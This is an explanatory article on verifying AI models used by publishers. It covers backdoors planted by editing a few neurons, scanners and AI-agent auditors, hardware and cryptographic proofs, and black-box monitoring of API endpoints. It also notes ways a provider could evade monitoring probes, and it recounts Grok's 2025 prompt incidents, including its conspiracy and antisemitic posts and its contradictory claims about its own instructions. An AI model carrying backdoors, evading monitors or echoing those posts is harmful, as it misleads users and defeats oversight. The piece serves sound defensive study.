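Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-weight model by altering seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in its last feed-forward block. In tests on recorded conversations, the backdoor activated in at least 98.8% of those containing the trigger and in none of the others. Normal performance fell only slightly. A larger model solved 62% of a set of competition maths problems before the change and 58% or 60% afterwards, depending on the trigger. Each altered neuron contributes about one token of the planted text, so the method suits a short, fixed output such as a command or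 a web address, but would be a poor way to slant a summariser's tone.

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) with its declared base model, both before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights "broadly and diffusely", as ITPro quotes the advice, while an implant changes a few neurons a lot. One simple way to measure this is to calculate the relative change for each neuron n:

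d_n = ‖w′_n − w_n‖ / ‖w_n‖

Here w_n is the vector of the neuron's weights in the base model, w′_n is the corresponding vector in the checkpoint, and the double bars denote a vector's length.

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, each with a weight vector of length 1. Fine-tuning that changes each neuron by 1% produces a total change of √(12,000 × 0.01²), or about 1.1. An implant that changes only seven neurons, each by 100%, produces a total change of √7, or about 2.6. These totals are close enough that a single figure for the whole layer could miss the implant. The seven neurons would stand out in a neuron-by-neuron comparison, even if the attacker also fine-tuned the model to disguise the edit and changed the other neurons by 1%.

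A publisher can also compare a quantized copy with the original. If the weights were simply rounded to the nearest 0.01, none should move by more than 0.005, so a larger difference needs an explanation. Some quantization methods adjust weights further to reduce errors, and the publisher would have to allow for that.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original is much less effective against a backdoor that an attacker planted by training on poisoned data. Anthropic's sleeper agents, for example, learned their backdoors through ordinary training, which changes weights throughout the model. The publisher would see a broad change, just as it would after legitimate fine-tuning.

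The supplier may also name the wrong base model. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that a supplier can falsify a model's documentation and describe a modified copy as an original. Cisco's free tool checks whether two models share an origin. It first compares their designs and, if doubt remains, compares features of the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent tokens. If a supplier's model is unrelated to its declared base, the subtraction is meaningless, and the publisher has good reason to question the supplier.

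### AI agents as auditors

A publisher may not have the original weights. TrojAI's weight analysis tried to detect backdoors without them by learning from many example models, and Microsoft has tried using AI agents. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 models altered with Lazarus and 103 unaltered public models, and gave them one at a time to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had up to two hours to inspect each model's weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

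| Auditor | Altered models judged altered | Altered models judged clean | Clean models judged altered | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases, the agent reached no decision or the audit failed. Astra was correct in 83 of its 84 accusations, but it never cleared a model, so a publisher would learn little about a harmless one. Opus 5.5 cleared 143 models, but 47 of them had been altered.

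The researchers also built a small detection program, based partly on the checks the agents had used. It checks the last feed-forward block for neurons with unusually large or small weights and for other patterns that Lazarus edits tend to leave. It caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only 31 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct at the measured rates. The altered models were also all variants of three base models, made with the attack the program was designed to find, and its training set included some variants from the same family.

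The paper partly answers the complaint by Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam about missing error rates and audit costs. It gives error rates for a laboratory test, but its only information about cost is the two-hour limit. Kirkwood also warned that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test other kinds of edit.

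Agents do worse when they can only read the weights as text. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave Astra two small language models with 190 million weights each and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could open the files but couldn't run code. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it through later fine-tuning. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six.

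The perfect score may also be less impressive than it looks. The researchers had trained the two models separately, so the models differed in many ways. Astra found that some rare tokens showed signs of training in only one model and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish that the backdoor produced.

The harder case is closer to what a publisher faces, because a tampered download is usually a modified copy. Astra had both the clean model and the poisoned one, but without code it couldn't subtract them, which a short program can easily do. Given pairs of adapters, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials, a result that would occur by luck only about 1% of the time. But those malicious adapters had a permanent bad trait, such as always lying. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra scored 13 and 17 out of 32 at two settings, no better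 than guessing. It never identified a trigger.

Reading weights as text is also impractical for large models. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) estimates about ten characters per weight, so an 8-billion-weight model would fill 80 billion characters. Agents that audit such a model need calculation tools, which Microsoft's agents had.

### Proving which weights a remote service runs

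A publisher that rents a model over the internet has no model file to hash. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif lists switching customers to weaker models without notice among the threats to AI supply chains. Sharif proposes that providers sign each output together with a record of the model that produced it. The signature identifies who is responsible, but a dishonest provider could sign a false record. Stronger proofs come from the hardware, from repeating part of the computation, or from mathematics.

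Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificate. That software can also hash the weights and add the result to the report. A newsroom using a closed model can compare this hash with last week's to see whether the weights have changed, though the hash doesn't show what the model contains.

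Attestation adds little delay. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Attestation is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the servers, which a provider always has to its own. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers in their possession. Some of the tools are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration of one such standard used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

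TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, checks a service's model without special hardware. As the service writes a reply, it records the largest activations in the model's last layer in compressed form. The checker, who has a copy of the weights, runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model and compares the activations. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which would change an ordinary hash of the activations, so TOPLOC allows small discrepancies. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262,144 bytes for all the last-layer activations in a model with 4,096 activations per token and two bytes for each.

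In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because the checker can process the whole reply at once instead of producing it one token at a time. But the checker needs the weights, so TOPLOC suits open-weight models on rented servers. A customer of a closed service would need an auditor whom the provider trusts. TOPLOC could also miss an edit like Lazarus, because the altered neurons do almost nothing on ordinary prompts and the difference might fall within the allowance for rounding until the trigger appeared. Nobody seems to have tested this.

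A zero-knowledge proof requires neither trusted hardware nor a copy of the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of its weights, and then attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Producing the proof is slow, however. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, needed up to 15 minutes to prove the result for a 13-billion-weight model, although the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. A news chatbot couldn't make its readers wait that long, but its provider could prove a small random sample of replies afterwards. In October 2026 Microsoft Research announced Magnetar, which proves the results of general programs and offers what it describes as major speed gains, but the announcement doesn't mention running language models.

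These methods identify only the weights. The system prompt or the fetched documents could change without affecting the result unless the provider's proof also covers them. Most customers have none of these proofs and can only watch the replies for signs of change.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply similar methods to pictures, video and sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, designed the format. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file. The record contains a hash of the content and may also list the device, the edits and whether an AI system generated the content. If someone later changes the content without updating the record, the hash no longer matches.

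Screenshots don't include the record, and many websites remove it when users upload a picture, so a missing record isn't evidence that a picture is fake. A valid signature can also be wrong. In 2025, a photographer found that one of Nikon's cameras could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

A generated picture can have valid Content Credentials even if the model that made it has a backdoor. If an illustrator asks a backdoored generator for a dog and gets a cat, the picture can still have a valid record that correctly names the generator. C2PA has since extended its format to models and training datasets, according to Zeng and colleagues, so a picture's record could in principle link to a signed record of the exact model that generated it. If that model later turned out to have a backdoor, a picture desk could use the records to find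 every illustration that came from it.

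## Monitoring 189 language model services from outside

A publisher that rents a language model sends its requests to an endpoint, a network address at which a provider serves one model. Many providers label an endpoint with a fixed version of the model, and customers build products assuming it will stay the same, but they can't inspect the weights to check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to notice changes through the providers' APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses. The researchers used it on 189 endpoints at ten providers, querying them every hour for more than four months in 2025.

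The method relies on log probabilities, or logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token, so probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 have logprobs of 0, −0.69 and −4.6. Some providers return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with each reply. A tester can learn far more from these than from the reply itself, which shows only the chosen tokens. The researchers got replies from 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs.

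### Why identical requests return different logprobs

The software computes the logprobs before it randomly picks a token, so that choice doesn't affect them. They still vary between identical requests. When the researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob moved slightly around its average.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model does billions of additions for every token. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip groups the additions. The logprobs for "x" therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Consecutive requests may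 also go to machines with different chips or software.

Chauvin and colleagues treat each logprob as a noisy measurement and compare averages, because requiring identical logprobs would raise constant false alarms.

### From one letter to an alarm

The tester sends "x", asks for one token of output and records the logprobs that come back. After N such requests in one period and N in another, the tester averages each token's logprob within each period and computes

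S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the two periods, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. The lists don't always contain the same tokens. If a token is missing from a list, the tester gives it the lowest logprob in that list, because its true value can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.10, −2.50 and −4.00 in the first period and −0.20, −2.10 and −3.70 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30, so S is 0.80 / 3, or about 0.27. The first token's probability has fallen from about 90% to 82%, and the second's has risen from about 8% to 12%.

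A permutation test checks whether an S of 0.27 is larger than the endpoint's normal noise is likely to produce. A program pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the real split into "before" and "after" is equivalent to a random one, so its S should be typical of the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the real one. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.27, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that the endpoint changed.

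The study covered a combined 42.8 years of monitoring across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised nearly 19,000 alarms even if no provider had changed anything. The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule for real endpoints. Each hour, a program compares two neighbouring windows of 24 hourly replies. It reports a change only if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean for that endpoint, calculated over 100 values.

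The S of 0.27 in the example would not raise an alarm because it is well short of 1.0. If the endpoint's usual S were 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.27 would meet the second condition, at 24 standard deviations above the mean. An S of 1.0 means that tokens have on average become 2.7 times more or less likely. A logprob of −0.10 can rise by only 0.10, so most of a large S usually comes from less likely tokens. The rule probably missed many small changes that the permutation test could have detected.

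### Results on altered models

To measure how well the method detects changes, the researchers made their own. They built a benchmark, TinyChange, with 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made these versions by training the models a little further, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise. They then used three methods to compare ten replies per prompt from each altered model with ten from the original.

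| Method | What it compares | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one round of queries an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A full comparison needs 20 rounds, or 20 hours of data. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the two seem about equally accurate overall, but logprob tracking costs less than a two-thousandth as much. It has a clearer lead on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers had removed 1 weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions reached that level only when 1 in 16 had been removed, and model equality testing only when half had been.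 Sending prompts longer than "x" raised the AUC by only about one percentage point.

Changes from LoRA adapters were hard for all three methods to detect. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. However, the researchers used a learning rate of only one millionth, and an adapter made for a house style or propaganda would probably have a stronger effect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained adapters with a learning rate 100 times higher, and their test, which compares text, detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples.

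### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The strict rule flagged 37 changes at 29 of the 189 commercial endpoints. The table gives each provider's monitoring time, summed over its endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
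| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

This is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, but the researchers detected none. Two changes on free endpoints for Mistral models also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so there may have been slightly fewer than 37 separate events.

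Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served them. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model, closed models had about a quarter of the monitoring time and 3 changes, or roughly 0.3 per endpoint per year, against 1.1 for open-weight models. The company that runs an open-weight model can quantize it, change the serving software or switch to another version, even though the developer can't alter weights that people have already downloaded.

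In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about changes they had noticed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real or what caused them.

The logprobs can sometimes indicate what kind of change occurred. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. At a Crusoe endpoint serving a DeepSeek model, a different token became the most likely one.

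### Comparing the wording of replies

Many services return no logprobs, so a tester has only the text to go on. In March 2025 these services included Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Mistral, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because the answer usually gives only its family name and developer, and a line in the system prompt can make it name a different model. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing, but these were only about 50% accurate at distinguishing models from their quantized copies, the same as guessing.

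Statistical comparison works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. The tester sends the same prompts to the copy and to the service, collects several replies from each, and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average count for two replies from the trusted copy, B is the average for two replies from the service, and C is the average for one of each. If the same model wrote all the replies, the three averages should be nearly equal and D close to 0. If A is 12, B is 14 and C is 11, D is 4. A permutation test then shows whether 4 is more than chance would produce.

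With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker when the service differed only in storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test also detected a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts asked it to continue Wikipedia articles, so training on one subject had changed how the model wrote about others.

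In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its replies were less varied than the original's, but serving settings could explain this, so it does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could affect the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

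The same test can check resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. At one of them, the replies attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from OpenAI's own on two sets of mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the questions asked.

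Sending each prompt ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer from the genuine model. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues avoids this by sending each of 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations only once. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 replies with a trusted copy of the model, then scores these and the service's reply by how unlikely their words are under the copy. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. When the service runs the same model, the ranks for all the prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a cheaper model that produces less likely words, the ranks bunch up near 1, which a standard test for evenness detects.

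The rank-based test reliably detected hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety rules. It was moderately good at detecting models quantized to 4 bits per weight, but all the methods Zhu and colleagues tried were poor at detecting 8-bit versions. A trivial difference can also cause an alarm. On Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model, model equality testing reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the two tests gave similar results.

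Both tests need a trusted copy of a published model to check whether a service matches it, so they suit open-weight models. With a closed model, a tester can use model equality testing to compare the service's current replies with ones saved earlier. The rank-based test doesn't work this way because it needs the model's own probabilities.

### Inputs where two tokens tie

In February 2026, the four researchers behind logprob tracking and two colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), looks for border inputs, prompts where the model gives its two most likely next tokens almost the same score.

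The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of token is. If two tokens lead all the others and the first one's score is higher by Δ, the model picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

where T is the temperature. If the scores are equal, p is 0.5 at any temperature. Now suppose a small change to the model raises the first score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises to 0.5025, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 0.99995. The model used to alternate between two tokens, and now it always gives the same one.

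Exact ties would almost never happen without rounding, which makes them common enough to find. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps as border inputs those that get different replies. The team found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs and sends each input three times at every later check.

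Three replies are a very small sample. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three will match one time in four even when nothing has changed. The team therefore averaged the difference over the five prompts. On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting one only if the average difference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. One matches a public notice from Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 began sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to one with 14 billion. None of the 37 alarms in the 2025 study had confirmation this good. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per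 year, nearly three times the 2025 rate, but the sample is small and the endpoints were different.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so the tester has to search for new ones at every endpoint, and again after a change. The border method also requires access to the model's first output token. It failed on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock because those models write hidden reasoning before they answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids the search for border inputs by using the same fixed prompts at every endpoint.

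### Honest providers that serve one model differently

A provider can run exactly the model it advertises and still fail these tests because it sets a different temperature, discourages repetition, or adds a short default system prompt, usually without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tries to separate these differences from real substitution, focusing on providers that answer a small share of requests with a cheaper model.

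Their test, API-TAIL, requires the weights of the advertised model. It runs each reply through that model and measures how surprising the words are:

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, or its negative logprob. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution. Suppose a reply has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1. If the total surprise is 30, z is (30 − 25) / 5, or 1. If it is 45, z is 4, and another model may well have written the reply.

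A provider's settings shift the scores of all its replies together. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to about zero and uses it from then on. Replies from a substitute model still stand out individually, so the program counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. The researchers set the limit by generating their own replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most tolerant result.

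The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints already classed as honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that advertised Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with something else.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
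| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

With short replies, the alarm went off only if more than 7 of the 200 replies stood out. A 10% substitution replaces about 20 replies, but if the substitute writes much like the original, the number that stand out can easily stay at or below 7. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%. For long replies from the developer's platform, the previous release remained undetectable at every number of requests the researchers tried.

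The test needs to tolerate legitimate differences in configuration. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that discourage repetition out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short replies. Under the new calibration, model equality testing and the rank-based test never detected a 10% substitution. The researchers had adapted these two methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

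This tolerance is also a drawback for a news publisher, because a new default system prompt could change the tone of the publisher's summaries, and API-TAIL treats at least one such prompt as legitimate. It still flagged an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. API-TAIL is the better choice for someone who suspects a supplier of cheating, but logprob tracking or border inputs are better for finding out whether a service has changed in any way.

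### Changes a monitor can miss

Chauvin and colleagues cite hidden backdoors as one reason to monitor endpoints, but none of these studies tested a model with a planted trigger. Whether the prompt "x" would reveal a backdoor probably depends on how the attacker planted it. Fine-tuning tends to shift a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, as Gao and colleagues saw with computer code, so a backdoor added by ordinary training might change the logprobs for "x". Microsoft's Lazarus edits barely change a model's responses to ordinary prompts, so their effect on "x" could be too small to distinguish from rounding noise.

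Sending more prompts helps little if the trigger is rare. If 1 prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, an audit of 200 ordinary prompts has a 0.2% chance of including such a prompt.

The monitoring can also miss short faults. A two-hour fault affects only 2 of the 24 replies in a window, so it moves the daily averages by a twelfth as much as a fault that lasts the whole window. The same happens if a provider sends one request in twelve to an altered machine. A slow drift might not raise an alarm either, because the rule compares each day only with the one before.

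A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" and answer from an unaltered copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a company's reputation would deter this, but an intruder or a dishonest employee would have less to lose. Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. At the same prices, that would raise the cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

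These tests also cover only the endpoint. Someone using a chatbot in an app gets no logprobs and can't set the temperature. If the app searches the web, its answers change with the news. The 2025 study monitored xAI's API, so it did not test the Grok chatbot on X, whose instructions xAI changed that year.

An alarm does not show whether the publisher's summaries have become worse or more slanted. To check, the publisher has to compare answers from before and after the change, and testing for a modest slant on one topic takes about 1,100 answers from each period. The provider may have withdrawn the old version by then, so the publisher should save the first set in advance. With less than one alarm per endpoint per year, the publisher could reasonably run this larger test after each one.

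### What image services would need

None of these text tests works on images without changes, and Gao and colleagues list image models as future work. Researchers have begun with the narrower question of whether a service runs the image model it advertises. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) proposes tuning a prompt to one model so that this model draws a particular picture and other models draw something entirely different.

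Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use an idea similar to border inputs in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*. They blended the numerical representations of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in different proportions and recorded what five image models drew. Stable Diffusion 2.1 began to switch from dogs to bagels when the mixture was 35% bagel, and Dreamlike Photoreal at 60%. A prompt near one model's boundary gives unstable results on that model but usually consistent results on others.

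The model's owner has to create this prompt, because the search uses the model's internal values. A customer then sends it to the service ten times, and a vision-language model judges how many of the pictures depart from the original subject. If r is that share, the consistency score is

C = |2r − 1|

The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for ten pictures of the same thing. The service passes if its score is no higher than the one the owner measured. The method was right in 96% of comparisons on average across the five models.

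The pass mark is strict enough that an honest service can fail by chance. If the owner measured an even split, C has to be 0. An honest service that draws each subject half the time would then produce exactly five of each in only about a quarter of ten-picture sets, and would fail with the rest. Zhao and colleagues report no such failures, but they had only five genuine cases, one for each model. A practical version would need more pictures or a more lenient limit.

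Checking an image service every hour, as the 2025 study did for text, would require a cheap, stable measurement. If the service lets customers fix the random starting noise, an unchanged model should produce almost the same picture from the same prompt each time, so the tester could compare pictures directly. Otherwise, the tester would have to collect a set of pictures for each period. The tester could then measure the distance between sets with the formula from model equality testing, replacing the number of matching tokens with a similarity score for two pictures.

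Pictures also cost far more than single tokens. At an assumed 4 cents each, ten pictures an hour would cost about $3,500 a year, and ten a day about $146. The provider's prompt rewording and moderation filter could interfere, as they can with UFID and BlackMirror. A provider could remove most of these obstacles by offering customers a fixed starting point and a way to switch off rewording.

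## The changes to Grok's instructions on X in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it works inside X, the social network Musk also controls. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and it replies in public, usually in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, on the fact-checking site PolitiFact). Its replies changed suddenly in February, May and July 2025. xAI blamed each change on the model's instructions or the code that delivered them. If that is right, scanning the model's weights would not have found the cause.

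### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

In the days after xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, the model sometimes named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On 23 February an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of a new line in Grok's instructions, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It was in the part of the prompt that handles search results, as Walls's post in the Latin Times shows.

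xAI did not say when the line went in. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) described Grok as still naming Musk on 22 February, so the instruction may have been active for only a day or so. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

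Babuschkin also argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI left its prompts open for users to read (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). This openness did help, since users of a chatbot with a secret prompt would have seen only that its answers had changed. But users found the line after it had gone live, so they were doing the work of a reviewer. The Decoder reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident.

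It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the change. Babuschkin's first explanation suggests that nobody did, but The Decoder reports that reviewers missed it before a larger update. A company can prevent unreviewed changes by making review compulsory, but it needs better reviewers to catch changes that reviewers miss.

On 13 April The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump, and took this to be a deliberate change. xAI was not yet publishing its prompts, so outsiders could not check whether somebody had edited the instructions again.

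### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

According to xAI, someone modified the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white farmers there are the victims of an organised campaign. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions that drew these replies, including ones about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users noticed first, and the broadcaster CNBC then got similar replies.

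The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on 15 May it posted a statement, which VentureBeat prints in full. The statement called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said it had bypassed the company's review process. It did not name the person responsible or include the text of the edit. As heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, it also did not explain how an unauthorised person could access the prompt without anyone noticing at first.

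Outsiders had suspected the prompt before the statement. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that somebody who wanted to change a bot's output quickly, without caring about the side effects, would edit its prompt. But changes to a model's internals can also make it fixate on one subject. Platformer described Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified the part of its model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Readers could not tell which of the two causes was responsible, but an xAI engineer could find out by running the same weights with the previous day's prompt.

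Asking the chatbot did not establish whether it had been instructed to promote the claim, because its answers were contradictory and it could have invented either one. Its reply to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to do so. Its later reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci was that somebody had, and it included the supposed text of the instruction.

### July: antisemitic posts

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's instructions, which it had by then begun to publish. It now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported the change on 7 July, and by the next morning users were accusing Grok of a tilt to the right, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

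A second change, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, was not public. xAI updated code that runs before the bot's model does. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update brought back "deprecated" instructions, which it no longer intended to use. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with extreme activism. Users spread screenshots of the posts.

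The update was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, when xAI disabled the bot. This fits Czopek's timeline, in which Grok disowned its earlier posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. Pacific). xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. If it meant morning in California, the bot kept posting for at least three more hours.

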